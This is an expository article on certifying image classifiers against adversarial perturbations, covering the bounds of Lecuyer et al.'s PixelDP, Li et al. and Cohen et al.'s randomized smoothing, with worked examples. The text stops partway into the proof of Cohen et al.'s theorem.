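# Certifying neural networks with Gaussian noise: the randomized smoothing bounds of Lecuyer et al. and Cohen et al.

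## What it means to certify a classifier around one input

Randomized smoothing builds classifiers whose output provably stays the same under small changes to the input. It starts from an ordinary classifier, usually a neural network, and runs it on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise. The most frequent class becomes the answer. One can then compute from the vote shares a distance, called the radius, within which no change to the image alters that answer. Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, gave the first such guarantee at the scale of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the exact radius for Gaussian noise. Both papers respond to a weakness researchers had known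 about since 2013, that small changes to an input can change a neural network's answer.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported that they could take a correctly classified image, alter it so slightly that a person hardly notices, and get a wrong answer from the network. They used optimization to search for the smallest perturbation that moves the image into a chosen wrong class. The search succeeded on every image they tried, in every network they studied. Many of the altered images also fooled networks that they had trained on different data. Such an image is usually called an adversarial example.

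Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a single step can be enough to fool a network. They computed whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error, then moved every pixel by the same small amount in the direction that increased the error. On an ImageNet network the amount was 0.007, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image file. They explained that small changes add up because each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If an attacker shifts each of d inputs by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum moves by εmd, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Shifting each of them by one grey level moves the sum as far as changing about 590 inputs of average weight from black to white.

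### Norms and balls

A proof about small changes to an input requires a measure of their size. In this literature, an image x is a list of d numbers between 0 and 1, and a perturbation δ is a list of d changes to those numbers. The ℓ2 norm of δ is its Euclidean length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²). The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|. The ball of radius r around x is the set of inputs x + δ for which the norm of δ is at most r. This set is a round ball under the ℓ2 norm and a cube under the ℓ∞ norm.

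Cohen and colleagues point out that an ℓ2 radius of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 grey levels, ten pixels by 80, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8. In general, it allows a change of 255/√k levels in each of k pixel values, which is about two thirds of a grey level if the change is spread over all 150,528 values of the image above. So the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0 contains some quite visible local changes but excludes the perturbation that changes every value by one grey level, which has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5. Guarantees therefore convert poorly between the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms.

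### Certified radius, clean accuracy, certified accuracy

A classifier f is robust at x to radius r if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ of norm at most r. The largest such radius is the distance from x to the nearest point where the classification changes. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call it the maximal safe radius and note that computing it is intractable. Attacks and proofs can still bound it. An attack that succeeds at distance 0.8 shows that the radius is at most 0.8, and a proof that covers distance 0.5 shows that it is at least 0.5. The certified radius R is the lower bound from the proof, and it can be far below the maximal safe radius.

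Two statistics summarize a whole test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the classifier gets right. Certified accuracy at r is the share that it gets right with a certified radius of at least r. Take a toy test set of five inputs:

| Input | Answer correct? | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | yes | 1.2 |
| 2 | yes | 0.6 |
| 3 | yes | 0.3 |
| 4 | no | 0.9 |
| 5 | yes | none |

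Clean accuracy is 80%, since four of the five answers are correct. Certified accuracy is 60% at r = 0.25 (inputs 1, 2 and 3), 40% at r = 0.5 and 20% at r = 1.0. Input 4 is misclassified, so it never counts toward certified accuracy, however large its radius. Input 5 may be robust, but no one has proved it, so it counts only toward clean accuracy.

As input 4 illustrates, a certificate does not show that the classifier's answer is correct. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, make the same point about their own certificates, which can hold around an image that the network misclassifies. Nobody certifies correctness directly because, as Albarghouthi (2021) explains in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, no one can write down a mathematical definition of what it is to recognize a cat, so there is nothing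 to prove the network correct against. Certifying robustness requires no such definition because it only involves comparing the classifier's output at one point with its output at nearby points.

A certificate also covers only one kind of perturbation. Wong and Kolter mention manufactured glasses that defeated face recognition software and simple rotations that fooled image classifiers. A rotated photograph looks the same to a person, but most of its pixel values have changed, so it can easily lie outside any certified ball.

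A certificate covers only one input, so certifying 10,000 test images proves nothing about the next image, which needs its own certificate. That certificate is useful even if an attacker has already altered the image. If the alteration is smaller than the certified radius around the altered image, the original lies within that radius, and the classifier would have given it the same answer.

### Surviving known attacks

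Most defences of the period came without proofs. Their designers ran the best available attacks and reported how often they failed. Defensive distillation shows what can go wrong. The designer trains one network, records the probabilities it assigns to each class, and trains a second network to reproduce them. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, found that this cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. They attributed the gain to distillation making the gradients that attacks follow 10³⁰ times smaller.

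Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, then built three stronger attacks and found adversarial examples for 100% of images on distilled networks. Distillation had only made these examples hard to find with the earlier attacks.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 that came without proofs. Seven relied on making gradients useless to the attacker, and new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. Athalye and colleagues note that an attacker needs only one method that works, so a defender has to show that no method can.

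Even a strong attack on a sound defence can make a network look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) ran projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack, on a network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, the network was wrong on 39% of test images, including those it misclassified without an attack. An exhaustive method put the true figure at 49%, so the attack had missed an existing adversarial example for about one image in ten.

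### Exact verifiers

By 2017 several groups were writing software to prove whether a network has adversarial examples near a given input. Exact verifiers, also called complete verifiers, take a network, an input and a radius. Given enough time, they either prove that no adversarial example exists within that radius of the input or produce one.

The obstacle is the network's nonlinear units, most commonly rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive inputs unchanged and output zero for negative ones. If we knew the sign of every ReLU's input, the network would reduce to a linear formula and a standard linear program could check the ball. But n ReLUs allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of signs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) prove in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, so no one expects an algorithm that is fast in every case.

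Reluplex is a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for values that meet a list of constraints. Here the constraints describe the network and a violation of the property, so if no values fit, the property holds. Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input and one for its output, and temporarily allows values that break the ReLU relation between them. It fixes these violations one by one, and splits a unit into its two cases only when the fixes do not suffice. This method could handle 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each, whereas earlier dedicated tools had managed 10 to 20 hidden units. Researchers are still extending the solver, for instance to convolutional networks in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026).

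Tjeng and colleagues used integer programming instead. Each ReLU gets a variable that must equal 0 or 1, for off or on, and a commercial-grade optimizer searches over the combinations. Computing bounds on every unit's input first makes this feasible, because most ReLUs never switch inside a small ball and so need no variable. In one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLUs, only 312 on average remained undecided. The program ran 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, and the largest network it handled had 107,496 units.

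That figure of about 100,000 is the limit Cohen and colleagues report for exact methods in 2019, and it overstates what those methods can do. The large network classified CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, and got 73% of the unaltered test images wrong. Its training had kept the ReLUs from switching, which speeds up verification but makes the network less accurate. Training has a large effect on verification time. Two MNIST networks with the same architecture took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image, and the slower one had not been trained for provable bounds.

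### Conservative verifiers

Conservative verifiers give up completeness for speed. They replace the set of outputs that the network can produce on the ball with a simpler set that contains it. If every output in this larger set gives the same class, the prediction is constant on the ball. Otherwise, the verifier does not certify the input, which may still be robust.

The simplest version computes bounds on each unit's output, layer by layer. Suppose two units both output x and the next unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but if x ranges over [−1, 1] and the method tracks only an interval for each unit, it bounds the difference by [−2, 2]. Such errors accumulate with depth.

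Convex relaxation keeps more information. Wong and Kolter replace the bent graph of each undecided ReLU with a triangle that contains it. Finding the top class's smallest lead over a rival under this relaxation is a linear program, and they bound its solution with roughly one backward pass through a modified network. They also train the network to raise this bound. On MNIST, they proved that no attack within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 could push the error above 5.8%. The concurrent *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) used a different relaxation on networks with one hidden layer and proved a bound of 35%.

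Without the special training, the bounds are very loose. For an ordinary MNIST network, Wong and Kolter could prove only that the error under attack is at most 100%. Tjeng and colleagues computed exact answers for small networks and found that the best conservative bound in ℓ∞ was less than half the true distance. The special training also raises clean error, from 1.1% to 1.8% on MNIST and from 9% to 22% on a harder set of clothing images. Computing the bounds takes about one pass per input coordinate, which Wong and Kolter call completely infeasible for ImageNet.

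Lipschitz bounds require the least computation. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in its output to change in its input. If the network's constant is L and the top class leads every other by a margin m, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below m/(√2·L) can change the answer. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound on L. For AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, Szegedy and colleagues computed layer constants between 2.75 and 11, whose product is about 793,000. With a margin of 10, the certified radius would be about 0.00001.

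Much of that looseness comes from using one slope for the whole input space. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, observe that an ideal robust classifier is nearly flat within each class and steep at the borders, so a global constant reflects only the borders. They prove a guarantee from the local slope around x, but nobody can compute that slope efficiently for general networks. The other option was to force the global constant down during training, but *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) reports that the resulting networks underfit, and that extra capacity and longer training barely improved the certificates. No deterministic method worked on ImageNet in 2018, though such methods reached larger networks from 2021 on.

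### Gaussian noise and the function Φ

All these verifiers analyze the network's internals, whereas randomized smoothing needs only the network's predictions on noisy inputs and a few facts about Gaussian noise.

Adding Gaussian noise at level σ means adding to each coordinate an independent random number from the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. In d dimensions, the noise vector has a length of about σ√d. For σ = 0.25 and a 224 × 224 colour image, that is about 97, much longer than an adversarial perturbation of length 1. But the noise typically moves the image by only about σ along any single direction fixed in advance, such as the direction of an attack. This helps explain why networks tolerate random noise so much better than chosen perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues found that a network still classified 51% of MNIST digits correctly after they added noise with σ =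 1, which made the digits hardly readable. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

The function Φ(t) is the probability that a normal random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. For example, Φ(0) = 0.5, Φ(1) ≈ 0.84 and Φ(2) ≈ 0.98. Noise at level σ moves the image by less than t along a given direction with probability Φ(t/σ).

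The inverse, Φ⁻¹, turns a probability back into a distance measured in standard deviations: Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28, Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.999) ≈ 3.09. It grows without limit as the probability approaches 1, but slowly. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only about three quarters of a standard deviation.

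## 2018: Lecuyer et al. derive a certificate from differential privacy

Lecuyer and colleagues at Columbia University posted a certification method called PixelDP in February 2018 and presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. A PixelDP network adds random noise at one point in its computation and outputs the class with the highest average score over many runs. The noise limits how far a small change to the image can move these averages. If the top class's lead is too large for a change of a given size to overcome, no change of that size can alter the output. The proof of this limit comes from differential privacy, a theory for releasing statistics about a group of people without revealing much about any one of them.

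### Differential privacy

Suppose a survey asks people whether they have committed some illegal act. Each respondent secretly flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, they flip again and answer "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. Someone who committed the act answers "yes" with probability 3/4, and someone who did not answers "yes" with probability 1/4. A single "yes" is therefore weak evidence, but the surveyor can correct for the coin flips in the total and estimate the share of people who committed the act.

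In this survey, changing the truth about one person changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most 3. Differential privacy generalizes that property. A randomized algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all databases d and d′ that differ in one row and every set S of possible outputs,

P(A(d) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(A(d′) ∈ S) + δ.

The survey meets this definition with ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and δ = 0. The smaller ε and δ are, the less an observer can learn about any one row from the output. The inequality holds in both directions because d and d′ can swap places.

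PixelDP treats the image as the database and its pixels as the rows. Instead of comparing databases that differ in one row, it compares images that differ by a perturbation α of norm at most L. This is legitimate because the definition of differential privacy works with any measure of distance between inputs. The image need not be secret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes this use of privacy as "conceptual rather than sociological". An adversarial example exists only if a small change to the input has a large effect on the output, and differential privacy limits that effect.

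Most work on differential privacy in machine learning instead aims to keep a trained model from revealing its training data. PixelDP does not provide this protection, as Phan, Thai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning*. They designed a training method that aims to provide both privacy for the training data and certified robustness.

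### From privacy to a certificate

An image classifier typically gives each class k a score between 0 and 1, and the scores add up to 1. Once the network contains noise, the score A_k(x) is random, and PixelDP picks the class with the highest expected score E[A_k(x)]. Differential privacy constrains probabilities, so Lecuyer and colleagues first had to turn it into a statement about averages. Their lemma covers any (ε, δ)-differentially private A whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. For every α of norm at most L,

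E[A(x)] ≤ e^ε · E[A(x + α)] + δ.

The proof takes three steps:

1. The average of a random number between 0 and 1 equals the area under the curve of its exceedance probabilities, so E[A(x)] = ∫₀¹ P(A(x) > t) dt.
2. For each threshold t, the outputs above t form a set, so the definition of differential privacy gives P(A(x) > t) ≤ e^ε · P(A(x + α) > t) + δ.
3. Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the lemma. The last term stays δ because the interval has length 1.

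If the outputs range from 0 to b, the last term becomes bδ. Negative outputs need a separate argument. An earlier version of the paper mistakenly stated the lemma for negative outputs too, but this did not affect the results for classifiers.

An attacker who wants to change the answer can lower the score of the top class k, raise the score of a rival i, or do both. The lemma limits each effect:

E[A_k(x + α)] ≥ (E[A_k(x)] − δ) / e^ε

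E[A_i(x + α)] ≤ e^ε · E[A_i(x)] + δ

The answer stays the same if the lower limit for k exceeds the upper limit for every rival. Multiplying through by e^ε and collecting the δ terms gives the robustness condition:

E[A_k(x)] > e^(2ε) · max E[A_i(x)] + (1 + e^ε) · δ,

where the maximum runs over all classes other than k. The exponent is 2ε because the top score can shrink by a factor of e^ε while the rival's score grows by the same factor.

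With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the values in the PixelDP experiments, the certificate holds if the top class has an average score of 0.60 and the best rival 0.05, because the right-hand side is 7.39 × 0.05 + 3.72 × 0.05 ≈ 0.56. In the worst case, the top score falls to 0.20 and the rival's rises to 0.19. If the rival's initial score were 0.06, the condition would fail. When only two classes have nonzero scores, the top class needs about 90% of the total.

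### Why δ is not a failure probability

A certificate with δ = 0.05 is not necessarily wrong for one image in twenty. The number can be misread that way because δ often stands for the chance of a serious leak in privacy research. For example, an algorithm that publishes the entire database with probability δ, and otherwise reveals nothing, satisfies the definition of differential privacy.

If the averages are exact, the certificate holds with certainty, because it concerns an average of bounded scores. Suppose the attacker gains complete control of the score in 5% of runs. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so each of those scores can change by at most 1, and the average by at most 0.05. The lemma already allows for this full change, and the robustness condition includes the allowance through the term (1 + e^ε) · δ.

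Nobody can compute these averages exactly for a deep network, so PixelDP estimates them from n runs, each with fresh noise. Lecuyer and colleagues bound the error of these estimates with Hoeffding's inequality. With probability at least η, the estimates for all K classes lie within √(ln(2K/(1 − η)) / 2n) of the true averages. For 10 classes, 300 runs and 95% confidence, this error bound is 0.10. PixelDP then checks the robustness condition using the low end of the interval for the top class and the high end for each rival.

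A certificate can be wrong only because of this sampling error, which the user can make as unlikely as they want with more runs. An attacker could exploit the error by submitting the same altered image many times until an estimate is wrong, or by gaining control of the source of randomness.

Extra runs take time but do not shrink the certified radius, because the guarantee applies to the exact averages, which the runs only estimate. If the goal were privacy, repeated runs would be a problem, since each one would reveal a little more about the data.

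Lecuyer and colleagues also tried a variant in which each run casts one vote for its top class instead of reporting scores. Voting gave higher certified accuracy because the class averages lie further apart and confidence intervals are tighter for proportions than for general scores. Accuracy under actual attacks was slightly lower. If the noise is added directly to the image, this variant is what later papers call the smoothed classifier, g. It returns the class that an ordinary network, the base classifier f, is most likely to give under noise.

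### Laplace and Gaussian noise

The certificate requires a source of noise with known ε and δ. Differential privacy provides two standard methods, called mechanisms, which add independent noise to each number that a computation produces from the input. The amount of noise depends on the computation's sensitivity Δ, the largest change in its output per unit of change in its input.

The Laplace mechanism draws noise from a distribution with a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially on both sides. It sets the standard deviation to

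σ = √2 · Δ · L / ε,

and gives (ε, 0)-differential privacy. Here Δ measures the change in the output by its ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. No δ is necessary because moving the peak a short distance multiplies the probability density at any point by at most a fixed factor.

The Gaussian mechanism sets

σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) · Δ · L / ε,

and gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε ≤ 1, with Δ measuring the output by its ℓ2 norm. It does need a positive δ. The ratio between two bell curves with different centres grows without limit in the tails, so no factor e^ε covers every output. Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, restate the known fact that the logarithm of this ratio is itself normally distributed. For centres a distance D apart, its mean is D²/2σ² and its variance is D²/σ². The δ pays for the outputs where the logarithm exceeds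 ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, the Gaussian formula gives σ ≈ 2.54 · Δ · L. A network with a sensitivity of 1 that is built to resist perturbations of size 0.1 therefore needs a noise level of about 0.25.

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2020) solve the formulas for the radius in *Towards Assessment of Randomized Smoothing Mechanisms for Certifying Adversarial Robustness*, for the case where noise is added directly to the image. Gaussian noise at level σ gives (ε, δ)-differential privacy on an ℓ2 ball of radius σε/√(2 ln(1.25/δ)). Laplace noise covers an ℓ1 ball of radius σε/√2. The choice of noise largely determines which perturbations the certificate covers, though Gaussian noise can also be used for ℓ1. In Lecuyer and colleagues' experiments with ℓ1 perturbations on CIFAR-10, Laplace noise did better at L = 0.1, with a certified accuracy of 73% against 65.4% at radius 0.19. At L = 0.3, Gaussian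 noise was consistently 1.5 percentage points better.

For a fixed noise level and δ, doubling the perturbation size L doubles ε, so one network can provide certificates of different sizes. For each image, PixelDP finds the largest L at which the robustness condition still holds, and this L is the certified radius. The construction bound, the value of L that the designer used to set the noise, is the same for every image.

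The textbook proof of the Gaussian formula requires ε ≤ 1, and the formula fails when ε is large enough. Balle and Wang prove that for large ε the noise must be at least Δ · L/√(2ε), but the noise given by the formula shrinks in proportion to 1/ε. For δ = 0.05, it falls below this minimum once ε exceeds about 13. *Reviewing and Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2019) describes using the formula outside its valid range as a long-standing mistake in the literature.

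PixelDP stays inside the range, which limits its certified radius to about 0.57σ, even if the top class receives the full score in every run. The textbook formula also requires more noise than necessary. By Balle and Wang's exact condition, σ ≈ 1.33 · Δ · L is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, which is about half the noise the formula gives.

A privacy-based analysis can avoid this looseness. *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, including Lecuyer, 2024) replaces the pair (ε, δ) with a curve describing how well any statistical test could tell two inputs apart. From this curve it recovers the exact radius that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 by other means.

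### Where to put the noise

PixelDP has to track a perturbation only up to the point where noise is added, while the verifiers of the time had to track it through every layer of a network. This is because any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm is itself differentially private, with the same ε and δ, a property called post-processing.

To prove this, let h be all the layers after the noise, let S be any set of final outputs, and let T be the set of noisy values that h maps into S. The final output lies in S exactly when the noisy value lies in T, so the privacy inequality for T is also the inequality for S.

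The argument holds for any h that receives the image only through the noise layer. Such an h can contain any number of layers, any activation function, and normalization steps that other verifiers could not handle. No connection from the image or an earlier layer may bypass the noise layer.

The sensitivity Δ is the Lipschitz constant of the layers before the noise, and how easy it is to compute depends on where the noise goes. Lecuyer and colleagues consider four places:

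- **In the image.** Nothing comes before the noise, so the sensitivity is 1.
- **After the first layer.** This layer is usually linear, and its sensitivity is a matrix norm. For ℓ2 perturbations and Gaussian noise, it is the largest singular value of the weight matrix.
- **Deeper in the network.** One can multiply the sensitivities of successive layers, but the product becomes looser with each layer, and batch normalization, a common step in image networks, does not seem to allow such bounds at all.
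- **In an autoencoder placed before the network.** An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Here it contains the noise layer, and the whole classifier counts as post-processing.

They recommend adding the noise early, where the sensitivity is easy to bound.

The certificate depends only on the noise at prediction time, but networks trained without noise had almost no certified accuracy, so noise is also added during training. When the noise comes after the first layer, training tends to enlarge the weights before it, because larger signals make the same noise matter less. Larger weights raise the sensitivity, which voids the guarantee. Lecuyer and colleagues therefore hold the sensitivity fixed, either by normalizing the weights or by projecting them back to an allowed set after each training step. Training is otherwise ordinary, with a single draw of noise per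 image at each step. The noise pushes the network to give the correct class a high score throughout the region it covers.

### An autoencoder in front of Inception-v3

Other certified defences could not handle ImageNet, partly because they required special training of the entire network. Google had released Inception-v3, a pre-trained ImageNet classifier with 48 layers and 23 million parameters. The fourth placement let Lecuyer and colleagues use it almost unchanged.

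They trained a small autoencoder with three convolutional layers and added Gaussian noise after the first. Limiting that layer's sensitivity to at most 1 was enough to fix ε and δ for everything that followed. They then placed the autoencoder in front of Inception-v3 and trained the combination for another 20,000 steps with the autoencoder's weights frozen, during which Inception-v3 adapted to the autoencoder's imperfect reconstructions.

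The autoencoder provides the guarantee and removes some of the noise, and the classifier recognizes the image. Since autoencoders are much smaller than classifiers, training one takes far less compute than training a new ImageNet network. From 2020 on, other researchers extended this approach by putting pretrained denoisers in front of pretrained classifiers.

### Accuracy and certified accuracy

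Lecuyer and colleagues tested PixelDP on five image datasets. Besides ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST, they used CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, and SVHN, which contains digits from photographs of house numbers. The table shows the clean accuracy of networks that all use Gaussian noise with ε = 1 and δ = 0.05 against ℓ2 perturbations.

| Construction bound L | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
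| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No defence | 99.2% | 96.3% | 95.5% | 78.6% | 77.5% |
| 0.03 | 99.1% | 96.1% | 93.3% | 73.4% | – |
| 0.1 | 99.1% | 93.1% | 87.0% | 62.4% | 68.3% |
| 0.3 | 98.2% | 79.6% | 70.9% | 44.3% | 57.7% |
| 1.0 | 11% | 28.2% | 44.3% | 22.1% | 37.7% |

Setting the construction bound L to 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 9 percentage points on ImageNet and almost not at all on MNIST. At L = 1.0, the noise level is around 2.5, and the MNIST network is no more accurate than guessing among the ten digits.

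On ImageNet, the network with L = 0.1 reached a certified accuracy of 59% at radius 0.09, and the network with L = 0.3 reached 40% at radius 0.2. According to slides from Lecuyer and colleagues' conference talk, the L = 0.1 network had a certified accuracy of 63% at radius 0.05 but zero at 0.1, while the noisier L = 0.3 network had 53% at 0.05 and 49% at 0.1. The drop to zero fits the formulas, since the limit on ε and the sampling error cap the radius at a given noise level, however clear the scores are. The same trade-off appeared on CIFAR-10, where the network with the least noise had the highest certified accuracy up to radius 0.03, the L = 0.1 network led from there to 0.14, and the L = 0.3 network led above that.

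These radii are small. An ℓ2 radius of 0.2 allows an attacker to change one pixel value by 51 grey levels or 100 values by 5 levels each. If the change is spread evenly over all 268,203 values of an Inception-v3 input, each value changes by a tenth of a grey level.

### Accuracy under attack

To measure the robustness of PixelDP networks beyond their certified radii, Lecuyer and colleagues attacked 1,000 random test images per network with Carlini and Wagner's method. Because noise makes gradients erratic, they averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each step.

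On ImageNet, attacks of ℓ2 size 0.5 reduced the undefended network's accuracy to 11%, while the L = 0.1 network's stayed above 60%. At size 1.5, accuracy was zero for the undefended network, 30% for the L = 0.1 network and more than 39% for the L = 0.3 network. The true robust accuracy lies between these figures and the certified ones, which are zero at such distances. Part of the gap may come from the attack missing adversarial examples, but part comes from the loose bound, which other researchers began to tighten within the year.

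Lecuyer et al. compared PixelDP with an earlier certified defence, the largest SVHN network that Wong and Kolter had released. That network has two convolutional layers and a clean accuracy of 79.6%, against 93.1% for the PixelDP network with L = 0.1. Under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5, PixelDP kept more than 55% accuracy and the older network less than 20%. These figures measure accuracy under one attack and are not certified accuracies. The comparison also favours PixelDP because Wong and Kolter had trained their network against ℓ∞ perturbations. It still shows the benefit of a method that works with large networks, since PixelDP could use a 28-layer network and much of its lead was present before any attack.

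The strongest defence without proofs at the time was a CIFAR-10 network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples. PixelDP with L = 0.1 nearly matched its accuracy on clean images (87.0% against 87.3%) and did about as well under ℓ2 attacks up to a size of roughly 1.2. PixelDP's certificates also allow a system to act only on predictions with a certified radius above some threshold and leave the rest to a person, which Madry's network does not. With a threshold of 0.05, PixelDP certified more than 60% of the images and classified 93.9% of those correctly. Under attacks up to size 1.1, these selected predictions were up to 10 percentage points more accurate than those of Madry's network on all images.

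### Weak results for the ℓ∞ norm

PixelDP did much worse against perturbations that change every pixel a little. At an ℓ∞ size of 0.01, its accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 was 69%, 8 points below Madry's network. At 0.06, its accuracy was zero, while Madry's network had 22%. On SVHN, PixelDP was slightly ahead of Wong and Kolter's network at 0.015 (58.8% to 57.1%) but behind at 0.03 (22.8% to 32.7%).

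The certificates were weaker still against ℓ∞ perturbations. A perturbation that changes each of n values by at most r can have an ℓ2 norm as large as r√n. An MNIST image has 784 values, so covering an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, for which Wong and Kolter already had certificates, takes an ℓ2 radius of 2.8. The PixelDP network with L = 0.3 had a certified accuracy of 91.6% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.19 and 65% at 0.39. Lecuyer and colleagues could instead have measured the first layer's sensitivity to ℓ∞ perturbations directly, but it is hard to compute tightly. They used crude bounds in its place and left better ones to future work.

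### The cost of a certificate

Training a PixelDP network takes hardly any longer than training an ordinary one. On CIFAR-10, a training step took at most 0.66 seconds, compared with 0.65 for an ordinary network. Defences that train on adversarial examples or solve an optimization problem at every step take far longer to train.

The extra computation comes at prediction time. Lecuyer et al. found that a certificate typically needed about 300 draws of noise, which took 0.42 seconds per image, 42 times as long as a single run of the network. Finding the top class without certifying it needed only about 25 draws and took three times as long as a single run. The runs are independent, so a user with enough hardware can do them in parallel, but the total computation stays the same.

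## September 2018 to February 2019: from a looser bound to the exact radius

Within a year of PixelDP, two groups had tightened its bound. Both used the smoothed classifier g, adding Gaussian noise directly to the image, and changed only the formula that turns the vote shares into a radius.

Let x be the image, x′ an altered copy, and D the ℓ2 distance between them. When Gaussian noise is added to x, the classifier f returns the top class A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. A certificate can use only these two probabilities, since f is otherwise a black box. The task is to find how large D can get before another class could overtake A at x′. The derivations below treat p_A and p_B as known, although in practice they are estimated by sampling.

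### Li et al. bound the shift with Rényi divergence

In September 2018, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, replaced the privacy inequality with Rényi divergence, a family of measures of how much two probability distributions differ. For distributions P and Q and an order α > 1,

D_α(Q‖P) = 1/(α − 1) · ln E_P[(Q/P)^α],

where E_P is the average over outcomes drawn from P. The divergence is 0 when Q equals P. A larger α gives more weight to outcomes that are much more likely under Q than under P.

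The argument compares the divergence an attacker can create with the divergence an attacker needs. For the first quantity, take P to be the distribution of noisy copies of x and Q the distribution of noisy copies of x′. The logarithm of the ratio Q/P is normally distributed, as in the Gaussian mechanism, and averaging the α-th power of the ratio gives

D_α(Q‖P) = αD²/2σ².

The classifier f turns each noisy image into a class label. By the data-processing inequality, this step cannot increase the divergence, because anyone who can tell the two sets of labels apart could also tell the underlying images apart. So the divergence between the vote shares around x and x′ is at most αD²/2σ² for any f. The inequality plays the same role as post-processing in PixelDP.

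For the second quantity, Li and colleagues look for the vote shares closest to the original ones in which A no longer leads. In the solution, A and B tie, and the remaining classes keep their proportions to one another. The divergence between these shares and the original ones is

−ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M), where M = (½(p_A^(1−α) + p_B^(1−α)))^(1/(1−α)).

M is a kind of average of p_A and p_B that leans toward the smaller one. If αD²/2σ² is below this value, the attacker cannot create enough divergence to change the answer. Solving for D and picking the most favourable order α gives the certified radius:

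R = sup over α > 1 of σ · √(−(2/α) · ln(1 − p_A − p_B + 2M)).

Suppose f gives class A with probability 0.9 and class B with probability 0.1, and σ = 0.5. For α = 1.5, M is 0.225, so the required divergence is −ln 0.45 ≈ 0.80 and the radius is 0.5 · √(2 · 0.80/1.5) ≈ 0.52. No other value of α gives a noticeably larger radius.

Li and colleagues compared this bound with PixelDP's over a range of values of p_A and p_B, using a grid search to find the best ε and δ for PixelDP for each pair. Their radius was always larger, and it was more than twice as large when p_A and p_B were far apart, as they usually are in practice. They still saw a clear gap between their networks' certified accuracy and their accuracy under attack, and suggested that the bound might not be tight or that stronger attacks might exist.

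### Cohen et al.: the theorem

Cohen and colleagues settled the first of these possibilities in February 2019. They also introduced the name "randomized smoothing", since their analysis no longer involved differential privacy. Their first theorem states that the smoothed classifier g returns A at every x′ with D < R, where

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The theorem holds for any function f from images to classes, including random ones. It still holds with a lower bound in place of p_A and an upper bound in place of p_B, so estimates can replace the exact probabilities.

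With only two classes, p_B = 1 − p_A. Since Φ⁻¹(1 − p) = −Φ⁻¹(p), the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With more classes, knowing that the remaining probability is split among several of them gives a larger radius. If p_A = 0.7 and a single other class has the remaining 0.3, the radius is 0.52σ. If the most likely other class has only 0.1, the radius is 0.90σ.

The radius grows without limit as p_A approaches 1. This is reasonable because Gaussian noise can reach any point in space, so f returns A with probability 1 only if it returns A almost everywhere.

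### The proof

Many base classifiers f return class A with probability p_A around x. The proof uses the worst case, which is the one that returns A least often around x′. If A still wins at x′ with that classifier, it also wins with the real one.

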